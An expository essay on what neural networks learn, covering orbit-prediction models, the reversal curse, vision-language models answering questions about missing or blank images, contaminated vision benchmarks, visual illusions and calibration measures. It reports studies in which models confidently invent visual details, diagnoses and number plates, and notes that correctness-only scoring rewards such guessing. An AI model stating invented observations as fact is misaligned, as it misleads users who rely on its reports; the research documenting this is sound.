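In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by the same force that makes apples fall. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network would resemble Kepler or Newton. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

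They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the equation that best fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The network's answers implied a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance. The network had apparently learned to continue orbits without representing the force that produces them.

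Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the problem to how the network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Neighbouring positions therefore started as unrelated symbols, as "blue" and "green" do in a language model. Training only partly corrected this, so the network lacked the accurate distances it needed to calculate a force that depends on distance.

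Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. A network that could look back on a long stretch of the orbit fitted an ellipse, as Kepler had. When they limited it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces. Both models predict the orbit, so accurate prediction doesn't determine which one a network will learn. The researchers did have the advantage of already knowing Newton's theory, and they limited the network's view of the past because two successive positions are enough to calculate the next in that theory.

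### Facts that work in only one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models may learn that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* without learning that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. They invented people and works like these so that the models couldn't have seen them before, and gave GPT-3 further training on 30 paraphrases of each fact. When the training sentences put the description before the name, GPT-3 supplied the name from the description in 96.7% of cases. When they put the name first, it supplied the description from the name in 50% of cases but never the name from the description, and it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

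The same imbalance showed up with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it identified Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

This is good evidence against the idea that these models stored each fact in a single place and could retrieve it to answer any question about it. It is weaker evidence that they couldn't reason, because they could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. People also recall some things, such as the alphabet, much more easily in the order they learned them.

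The failure also depends on how the model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which was trained with a different objective. GLM scored about 80% on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly reduced the problem in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) by also training a model on the same text in reverse order, with names kept intact. Neither change let the model perceive the people described in the text. The models tested are now several generations old, but the results show a weakness in how they learned from sentences, and adding camera input would not obviously have fixed it.

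### An accurate map and the present state of the world

A network can learn a world model from correlations. The Othello network and the random-walk taxi network learned theirs entirely from sequences of symbols. The evidence for large language models is less complete, because their world has no exact rules to check a model against. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect at most partial models that work in some contexts. The arrangement of colour words inside language models may be one such partial model.

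Even a perfect map would leave out what is happening now. If the city closed a street this morning, the taxi network would have no information about the closure until somebody added it to the input. The Othello network can track the changing board only because its input lists every move.

Sailors call this kind of calculation dead reckoning. The sailor in the windowless room could do it with a chart and a log of the ship's speed and direction, and for a while she might know quite accurately where the ship was. But if a current were pushing the ship sideways, her estimate would drift from the ship's true position, and she couldn't detect the error from the chart or the log. She would need to see the coast or get a report from someone who could.

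## What changes when a model is given images

An image gives a language model more than descriptions to work from, but it helps only if the model uses it when answering. A vision-language model can answer a question about a picture without using the picture, and the answer may sound the same either way.

### From a photograph to tokens

A vision-language model converts an image into the same kind of coordinates that it uses for words. As *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes, a network called the vision encoder processes small patches of the image, and the language network receives the converted patches as extra tokens. In the paper's experiments, these tokens came before the question. Attention then lets each word draw on the patches as well as on other words.

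If the water in a photograph is green, the numbers that represent its patches differ from those for blue water, and the model can give "green" a higher probability. But attention can also give the patches almost no weight. Developers usually build these systems on a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of text, so it can often predict an answer from the question alone. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, suspect that models therefore learn to answer without relying on the image. A right answer lowers a model's loss in training whether or not the model used the image.

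The shortcut of ignoring the images raises a model's loss less when most of the answers are the same. Suppose 100 training photographs come with the question "What colour is the sea?", and the answers are again 70 blue, 20 grey and 10 green. A model that ignores the photographs can't get its average loss below 0.80, while one that uses them could get close to zero. Now suppose another 100 photographs come with a question about the colour of a stop sign, and 98 of the answers are "red". Ignoring these photographs adds only about 0.10 to the average loss, so training does little to discourage it. And if every training question about a picture came with its picture, the model never had an example of what to do when the picture is missing.

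### Does this count as perception?

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* argues, as other skeptics do, that a model given images still doesn't perceive the world, because it only correlates pictures with descriptions. But the retina also turns light into signals, and a child has to learn which of them go with the word "blue". Anyone who thinks the child perceives through her eyes but the model can't perceive through a camera needs to explain the difference. Harnad would answer that the child can act on things and find out that she was wrong. Others would say that the child has experiences, but a model's answers about pictures can't settle whether it has them too.

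A more modest requirement is that the answers depend on the picture in the right way. If the sea in the photograph changes from blue to green, an answer about its color should change too. Researchers can test this requirement, and it matters more for false statements than the other two do. Asadi and colleagues argue that if a system's outputs hardly change when the image is removed, the system isn't basing its reasoning on the image.

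### Questions about pictures that nobody sent

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, birds, paintings, circuit diagrams and handwritten notes. They sent the questions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without any pictures. One question was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". They then used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty, and counted responses that did neither as "mirages".

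The models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a car's number plate as "BYR 3342" and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each gave anatomical details that fit its answer.

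The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most of the models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The models detected the missing picture more often in their ordinary chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces that the researchers used for their main tests, but this improvement disappeared when the prompt stated that there was one attachment. So the experiment partly measures how readily a model accepts a false statement about its input. That is still a serious fault, because a failed upload can create the same situation.

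In a separate test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of non-existent medical image. The model diagnosed diseases much more often than it reported normal results, and the diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Reporting bias might be one reason, since people have more cause to write about abnormal scans. The researchers again told the model that there was an attachment, so this test is better evidence of what models invent than of how often they do it.

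### How much of a test score needs the pictures?

Asadi and colleagues also gave four leading models six widely used tests of visual understanding, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. The table shows accuracy for three of the models on three tests, calculated from the numbers of correct answers in the paper. Each cell gives the figure without images first, then the figure with them.

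| Test | Options per question | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 4 | 48% / 76% | 50% / 68% | 45% / 81% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 5 | 44% / 66% | 49% / 66% | 38% / 78% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 5 | 44% / 62% | 45% / 64% | 32% / 69% |

Some of the retained accuracy is luck, since random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, which is a third of GPT-5.1's score on MMMU-Pro. The rest could come from knowledge of the subject, clues in the wording, or test questions that were in the training data.

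Asadi and colleagues write that models' accuracy without images was always greater than the accuracy that images added. But by their own counts, images added slightly more for Gemini 3 Pro on the medical and microscopy tests. On all three tests, images added about twice as many percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro as for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the newer model seems to have relied on them more.

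Researchers trained a text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large collection of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. The model had 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On questions it hadn't trained on, it beat all the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also produced plausible explanations that referred to features of X-rays it had never received.

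The small model had practised on 100,000 questions from the same collection, and had probably learned which answers the question writers tended to make correct. That wouldn't let it replace a radiologist, because a patient's X-ray doesn't come with four options written by those people. The result shows that the test doesn't reliably measure eyesight, so a high score on such a test isn't good evidence that a model reads X-rays as well as a doctor.

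Asadi and colleagues removed from the tests every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without its image. About a quarter of the questions remained. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the microscopy questions, with images, then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is worse than random guessing. The score was this low partly because the remaining questions were all ones that GPT-5.1 had answered wrongly from the text alone, so it lost the point whenever it gave the same answer again. Even three models guessing at random among five options would have removed about half the questions.

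Results on the cleaned version of MMMU-Pro suggest that the models do use pictures. None of the three had answered any of the remaining questions correctly without an image, but they scored between 67% and 73% when given the images. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

### What happened when the prompt admitted that the picture was gone

The researchers then asked GPT-5.1 the same questions without images, using two prompts. In the first, they didn't mention that anything was missing. In the second, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. GPT-5.1 was less accurate with the second prompt on all three tests in the table. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it did better with the first prompt in 23, worse in five and equally well in two.

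Asadi and colleagues think the model reasons cautiously from the question when it is told to guess. Otherwise, they think, it behaves as if there were a picture and picks up on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. They acknowledge that this is an inference. They tested only one model, and adding any instruction can change a model's accuracy.

Whatever the mechanism, the model had the same evidence in both cases. It answered the first without hesitation because the prompt implied there was a picture, not because it had seen one.

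The confident answers were also not empty, because they were right more often than the admitted guesses. This makes the problem harder to notice, but it doesn't justify the confidence. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 was right only 48% of the time without images, so an answer given as a plain observation would be overconfident. (The test's instructions asked for a single answer in a fixed format, which left little room to express doubt, but the 200 open-ended questions left plenty.)

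The model scored lower when it admitted that the picture was missing. A developer who scores answers only on correctness would therefore rate the model higher when it behaves as if it can see. Such scoring also rewards guessing more generally.

### Black pictures

A missing picture leaves no trace in the input, so a model might simply have nothing to notice. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, sent something instead. They gave nine vision-language models, all with publicly available parameters, 1,000 questions about photographs, and then repeated each question with a black rectangle in place of the photograph. This produced 9,000 pairs of a model and a question, which they sorted with three tests:

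1. Did statements such as "The image is completely black" become more probable? The probability per token had to rise to at least about 4.5 times its earlier value.
2. Did the model's probabilities for the words of its answer change much? The researchers measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.
3. Did the model decline to answer or point out the problem, or did it give an answer as if there were something to see?

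| Name of the response type | What happened when the photograph went black | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | Statements about a black image became little or no more probable | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | Those statements became more probable, but the probabilities for the answer hardly changed | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | Both changed, and the model still invented an answer | 28.1% |
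| Robust refusal | Both changed, and the model declined or mentioned the blank image | 47.8% |

Hong and Quan call this "sycophancy," meaning only that the model gave the kind of answer a user would expect even though it had detected that the image was blank. The name is odd, since nobody was pressuring the models.

Hong and Quan have good evidence that the models registered the black picture. Simple probes of internal activity could detect whether the picture was black with at least 99% accuracy in every model. Yet the responses seldom showed any sign of this. People read a sample of 25 visual-sycophancy responses and found that 20 answered directly, with no hint that anything was wrong. But Hong and Quan don't claim that the models use this information when they choose an answer.

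The models differed widely in how often they invented answers. All nine were right between 67% and 76% of the time with the real photographs, but with black ones, Molmo2-4B invented an answer 99.4% of the time and Qwen3-VL-32B only 1.1%. The two Qwen3-VL models fell into the robust-refusal group for 93% and 98% of the questions. All these models convert images into tokens, so having visual input doesn't determine whether a model invents an answer about something it can't see. Hong and Quan suspect that a change in post-training caused the difference, although other things also changed between Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL.

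Making a model larger helped less reliably. In the Llama 3.2 family, the share of invented answers to black pictures rose from 46% with 11 billion parameters to 76% with 90 billion. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, it fell from 46% in the smaller model to 40% in the larger one, but the share of visual sycophancy rose from 26% to 40%, while language shortcuts fell from 28% to 5%. The black pictures affected the larger Qwen model's probabilities more often, but the model still invented answers.

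A black rectangle is also an easy case. Hong and Quan replaced the photograph with an unrelated one containing none of the objects in the question. The Qwen3-VL models then reported absent objects as present in 12% to 14% of cases, far more often than they produced made-up answers for black pictures.

Researchers have had mixed success in correcting the problem. Hong and Quan trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer its answers to real photographs over its answers to black images, but the rate of invention rose from 46% to almost 100%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a training method that reduced the rate of mirages in ten models from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages from blank images disappeared, and most of the remaining ones came from real images of the right kind but not the ones the questions were about. However, the models sometimes declined to answer even when the image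 was good.

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) adds an outside check without changing the models. A separate encoder measures how well the question and the image match, and the system withholds the answer if the match is poor. The mirage rate, which had been at least 57% for each of 14 models, fell to 7.5%. Both methods reduce false confidence by making the system decline to answer when the evidence is missing, but neither improves the model's vision.

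### Signs of a mirage inside the network

A model might also ignore a picture it is given, which is harder to detect because its answer may still be right. Ben-Levi and colleagues looked for signs of this in the internal activity of two models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL.

They first labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave it in much the same words with and without the picture. They labelled an answer given with the picture as not mirage-like if the response without the picture stated that the picture was needed. They also had another model reword each question four times, because a small change in wording sometimes changed which kind of response a model gave. This gave them pairs of answers with opposite labels to almost the same question about the same picture.

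Linear probes trained on these pairs usually identified the label better than chance (50%). Their best results were 75% for Ovis and 81% for Qwen. A simple classifier given only the text of the answers scored between 45% and 67%, so the probes seem to have detected more than a difference in wording.

Another probe reached as much as 97%, but some of that agreement was to be expected because the probe's input and its labels came from similar comparisons. The probe used the difference between the model's activity with and without the picture, and the researchers had created the labels by comparing the model's responses with and without it.

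The labels are also uncertain. If a model answers "blue" about the sea with and without a photograph, it may still have used the photograph when it had one. Ben-Levi and colleagues call their labels a heuristic and their results correlational. They also hypothesize that mirages come in two forms. In one, the model ignores vision and answers from the text, and in the other, it forms something like a false picture internally and answers from that. If they are right, removing clues from the text of training questions would help only with the first form.

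### Evidence from mistakes

A model's wrong answer about a real picture can indicate whether the model used the picture. *ZoomGain* (2026) tests models on small visual details. Its wrong options include mistakes that models make from a coarse view of the whole picture and guesses they make without seeing it. A model that ignored the picture should have favoured those guesses. After correcting for models' preferences for certain positions in the list, the study found that they chose the guesses about half as often as expected and the coarse-view mistakes 1.34 times as often as expected. When they miscounted, 72% of their answers were off by exactly one. These errors look more like the result of seeing the picture poorly than of ignoring it.

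### Two lines of equal length

Optical illusions offer another test. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads that point inwards on one and outwards on the other, and one line looks longer even after you have measured both. A vision-language model could also say that one line looks longer, either because the picture affects it in a similar way or because it has read about the illusion.

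Watanabe (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, using 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. Some drawings showed the usual illusion, some reversed the parts that cause it, and others left those parts out. He asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 about each drawing in eight ways, with extended reasoning on and off, and collected 460,800 answers.

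When asked which line was actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusion answer less than 1% of the time. Haiku gave it 3% of the time with reasoning and 13% without. When one line or shape really was 10% larger, Sonnet picked the right one at least 99% of the time, as did Haiku with reasoning. Nobody had described these drawings, so the results suggest that the models do more than repeat descriptions.

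When asked which line *looked* longer, the models again gave the illusion answer, and they did so between 71% and 89% of the time even after being told that the lines were equal. For illusions with two sides to choose from, when Sonnet with reasoning chose a side, it picked the one that would fool a person 85% of the time. Reversing the drawing reversed the illusion, so a fixed preference for "top" or "left" would have scored only 50%.

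In one version the prompt contained a false statement, for example that the bottom line was slightly longer. Sonnet mostly agreed with the statement when shown the plain drawings, but when shown the illusions it mostly chose the side that the drawing favoured, contradicting the statement. A model that relied only on text would have done the opposite, or at least treated both kinds of drawing the same.

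However, the models also gave illusion answers to some drawings that contained no illusion. The Kanizsa figure has notched discs that make people see a triangle that isn't there. Turning the notches outwards destroys the effect, but the models still reported a triangle at least 90% of the time. In these cases they seem to have recognised a famous figure and given the usual answer for it.

Someone who asks which line looks longer, after saying that the lines are equal, wants to know how the drawing looks to people, so the models' answers about appearance shouldn't be counted as false. Watanabe concludes that he can't tell from his data whether the models are subject to something like the illusion or have learned how people describe such figures. He tested only two models, both from one company, and no people. But his results show that the models' answers can depend on fine details of a new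 picture, which is enough to count as perception in the modest sense.

### Easy for people

Models are still unreliable at looking at the images they are given. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions, to test whether a model gets the same kind of task right every time.

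The top five models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to get every version in a group right across repeated attempts. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, mistakes about position, direction or path made up 31%, and miscounted objects 23%.

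There were also more questions with pictures (316) than with text alone (228). But even allowing for this, the models must have got the picture questions wrong about twice as often. Letting the models reason for longer helped far less with vision than with text and symbols. If a model has misjudged where something is in the picture, further reasoning may just build on the mistake.

Each group began with a question that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got wrong, so the error rates don't measure how often models misread an ordinary photograph.

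### What newer models do better

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 2,876 difficult questions. The researchers kept only questions that three people had answered correctly, and removed those that models could answer from the text alone or already found easy. Even when one correct answer in three tries was enough, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved only 65.6%.

The improvement over an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was large but uneven. The score rose from 37% to 65% on questions about colour and from 11% to 27.5% on counting, where no other model did better. Newer models are much better at recognising the things in a picture and their colours, but they still often fail to count the things they recognise.

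Some newer models, such as the Qwen3-VL family, have largely stopped inventing answers about blank images. But Asadi and colleagues found that the newest version of a model sometimes produced more mirages than its predecessors. It is still hard to keep models from mistaking one real picture for another, even with special training.

Some mistakes recur across repeated attempts and different models. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a picture of a long shelf of law books and the question of whether two more would fit. They would fit in the visible gaps between the books, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered, on each of three attempts, that there was too little space. The company picked this example to illustrate its test, so it isn't evidence of how common such mistakes are. But in this case, a user who asked again, or tried another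 of the three models, would have got the same wrong answer.

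## What overconfidence is and how it is measured

The models sounded certain when they described pictures nobody had sent them, and the test measured that certainty of tone. Researchers also use the word "confidence" for at least three other things, and a model can be overconfident in one sense but not another.

### Four things called confidence

As it writes, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in "It's Paris" gives the probability of that exact wording. But "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, so researchers often collect many replies to one question and group them by meaning. If 40 of 50 replies mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 80%.

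An internal signal of accuracy is a pattern in the network's activity that a probe can use to predict whether the answer will be right. The signal may have no effect on what the model writes.

Stated confidence is how certain the model says it is, in words or numbers, such as "I'm 90% sure". An assured tone can also convey confidence without such a statement. For example, "The capital is Paris" sounds more certain than "I think it's Paris".

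Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can have well-calibrated probabilities and poorly calibrated statements, or the reverse. Most users see only the text, so they have to rely on the statements and the tone.

### Scoring ten answers

If a model answers ten questions with a stated confidence of 90% on each and gets six right, its confidence is 30 percentage points higher than its accuracy. This gap is the simplest measure of overconfidence.

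A simple gap can hide errors that cancel out. If the model also answered ten easier questions, stated 60% each time and got nine right, its average confidence and its accuracy over all 20 would both be 75%. The expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this problem by sorting the answers into bins by confidence and averaging the size of the gap in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

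Here N is the number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b. Both bins in the example are off by 0.30, so the ECE is 0.30.

The Brier score is calculated for each answer separately and then averaged. Each answer scores (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. In the first ten answers, the six right ones score 0.01 each and the four wrong ones 0.81 each, for an average of 0.33. Stating 60% confidence every time would have given an average of 0.24.

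| Confidence in ten answers, six of them right | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% for the right ones, 10% for the wrong ones | 0.10 | 0.01 |

A model that states 60% every time has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the four mistakes. The model in the last row has a worse ECE but is much more useful. Researchers therefore often also measure separation with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 when the confidence is always the same, and 1 in the last row.

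The Brier score also has a property that matters for training. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states c, the expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on c, so the best strategy is to state c = p. With p = 0.6, the second term is 0.24, and stating c = 0.9 adds 0.09. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one doesn't have this property, because the stated confidence doesn't affect the score.

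### What pretraining calibrates a model to

The pretraining loss is also a proper scoring rule. In the sea example, the loss was lowest when the forecast matched the shares of "blue", "grey" and "green" in the text. Pretraining therefore tends to calibrate next-token probabilities.

It is less obvious why this should also calibrate whole answers that can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why it might. Suppose that whenever a base model gives its top answer a probability of 70%, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of the top answer in such cases would reduce the loss, and pretraining is good at finding easy improvements like this. But the network can make this improvement only if, before it writes the first word, it has information about which answer it is likely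 to reach. That is plausible when the question is what the capital of France is, but less so when the answer requires a long calculation.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated exactly when it has no such improvement left to make. They assume that pretraining finds these improvements, but theory only partly supports this assumption, and the evidence for it is mostly experimental.

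The training loss compares a model's predictions with text, so a model can be well calibrated about what people write but wrong about the world. For example, if most of its training text named Sydney as Australia's capital, the model would predict Sydney. A model that is calibrated over a large set of questions could still make this mistake, because one in 20 of the answers it gives with 95% confidence is wrong, and Sydney could be one of those.

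### Base models and assistants

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, which can be answered with a single token. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt, but worsened when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

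The assistants made from these models looked poorly calibrated at first. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed this on several tests by adjusting the temperature, a number that divides a model's scores before they become probabilities. A higher temperature makes every forecast less extreme but keeps the options in the same order. Post-training seems to have made the assistants' probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them.

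According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 also documented that training on human preferences harmed calibration. They checked the public reports on nine more recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who can usually study a base model only if its developer has published it.

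Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and mathematics questions. They sampled 50 replies to each question and grouped them by meaning. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Post-trained models were often overconfident. In the talk that Freiberger described, Sinead Williamson, who co-wrote the paper, said that models are well calibrated on the whole. The paper's results support that statement much better for base models than for the assistants people use.

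Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, which helps to identify the cause of poor calibration. The base model and a version trained further on example answers, still by next-token prediction, were better calibrated than a third version that developers had also trained to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. The loss for that last stage isn't a proper scoring rule.

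Post-training doesn't always lead to overconfidence. When base models reasoned step by step about school mathematics, they were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the replies was much lower than its accuracy. Post-trained models that reasoned the same way were also underconfident on the school problems, but overconfident on harder ones.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, in which the prompt marks some text as the user's and some as the assistant's. The study gave six pairs of base and post-trained models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The table shows averages calculated from the paper's results.

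| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68% | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Post-trained, no chat format | 72% | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Post-trained, with chat format | 73% | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Post-training made the models slightly more accurate but much worse calibrated, and the chat format worsened calibration a little more. Expected calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the largest Llama model but from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma model, so the post-training method probably matters a great deal.

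*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that rewarding models for verifiably correct answers made them more overconfident about mathematics. But the ECE was already above 0.3 before this training, so the training can't have caused all of the calibration error. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for agreeing with planted wrong answers. The ECE on 1,000 other questions rose by only 0.006, which could easily have been chance. A bad reward doesn't necessarily do measurable harm to calibration, at least in a short training run.

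### What models state when asked

Even a base model with well-calibrated probabilities can be bad at stating its confidence. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for a percentage for each option in turn, the average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the assistants. This is unsurprising because in pretraining, "90%" is another piece of text to predict, and the people who wrote it weren't describing the model's accuracy.

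*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models for their confidence in their answers to six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic problems and underconfident on easier science and reading questions. People show the same pattern, which can arise without vanity or any other motive. If confidence responds only weakly to difficulty, it will be too high when questions are hard and too low when they are easy.

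Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Changing the person's age and the range let them vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question. For example, a guess about an 80-year-old man is very likely to be within 20 years, whereas a guess about a newborn is unlikely to be within one. The true probabilities come from US life tables.

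When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated an average probability of 34% that they were right, while the true probability was under 10%. Across all questions, models marketed for reasoning stated 53.5%, compared with a true probability of 54.2%. Ordinary chat models stated 66.5%, compared with 52.8%. Both groups guessed about equally well, so they differed almost entirely in how well they judged their guesses. The newest models tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

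Stated confidence also depends on things that have little to do with accuracy. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told three older models to answer as an expert or as a layman. The "experts" stated more confidence than the "laymen" but were about equally accurate. The researchers also asked models to estimate how many of ten questions they could answer, and had them answer the questions separately. On expert-level physics, this cut GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.43 to 0.21, with nearly the same accuracy.

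### More trust in its own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that a model's confidence depends on who seems to have given the answer. They showed each model a question with one of its four options as the answer, which appeared as the model's own earlier reply in one version of the prompt and in the user's message in the other. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the answer being true, as a percentage it stated, and as its choice from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high".

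Average confidence was higher for the model's "own" answers than for the user's, by 16 points when expressed as a probability, 18 as a percentage and 27 in phrases. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. If sycophancy had been the main influence on the models' confidence, it should have been higher for the user's answers.

Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. For answers in the user's message, the total was between 135% and 243%, depending on the method. For the model's "own" answers, it was between 198% and 315%.

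Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues think that a model finds an answer more credible because the answer appears to be its own choice. In normal use this would be partly justified, since the assistants' own choices were right 73% of the time, compared with 25% for a random option. In the experiment, the researchers supplied the answers and three quarters were wrong, so the test probably exaggerates the harm. But the effect also appeared on questions without listed options. On school mathematics problems, for example, confidence was 10 to 20 points higher for answers presented as the model's own, and calibration was worse.

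This suggests an easy remedy, which is to put the model's answer into a new user message and ask the model how likely that answer is to be right. The change in format gives the model no new evidence about the question.

### An accuracy signal that the stated number ignores

A model might state the wrong confidence because it has no information about its own accuracy, or because it has the information and doesn't use it. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked inside 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from three families to find out which.

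The researchers first asked the model each question 50 times to measure how often it answered correctly. They then trained a linear probe to predict this accuracy from the network's activity at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. In one Qwen base model, the probe's predictions correlated with the actual accuracy at 0.80, although the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the percentage the model stated when asked how sure it was.

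Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's activity. If the model based its stated confidence on the accuracy signal, the two directions should be similar. Their cosine similarity was below 0.04 in every layer, so they were almost at right angles.

That figure alone is less surprising than it may seem, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost at right angles. Miao and Ungar therefore compared ten directions for accuracy with ten for stated confidence. The two sets were 76° to 80° apart on average, compared with about 79° for random sets. By this test, the directions for accuracy and stated confidence were about as unrelated as random ones.

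The result depends on the method. Miao and Ungar instead took the difference between the average activity for high and low confidence, and did the same for accuracy. The two directions then had a similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. When it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning the directions were partly opposed. This fits the finding that GPT-4o was better calibrated when it gave its confidence and its answers separately.

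Miao and Ungar then used the probe's estimate of accuracy to correct the model's stated confidence. For each question, they shifted the network's activity along the direction for stated confidence by the amount expected to make the stated number match the estimate. On competition mathematics, this reduced the ECE from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral, from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama. Shifting activity along directions found in the base models also changed the confidence that the post-trained versions stated, so post-training had not erased this part of the mechanism.

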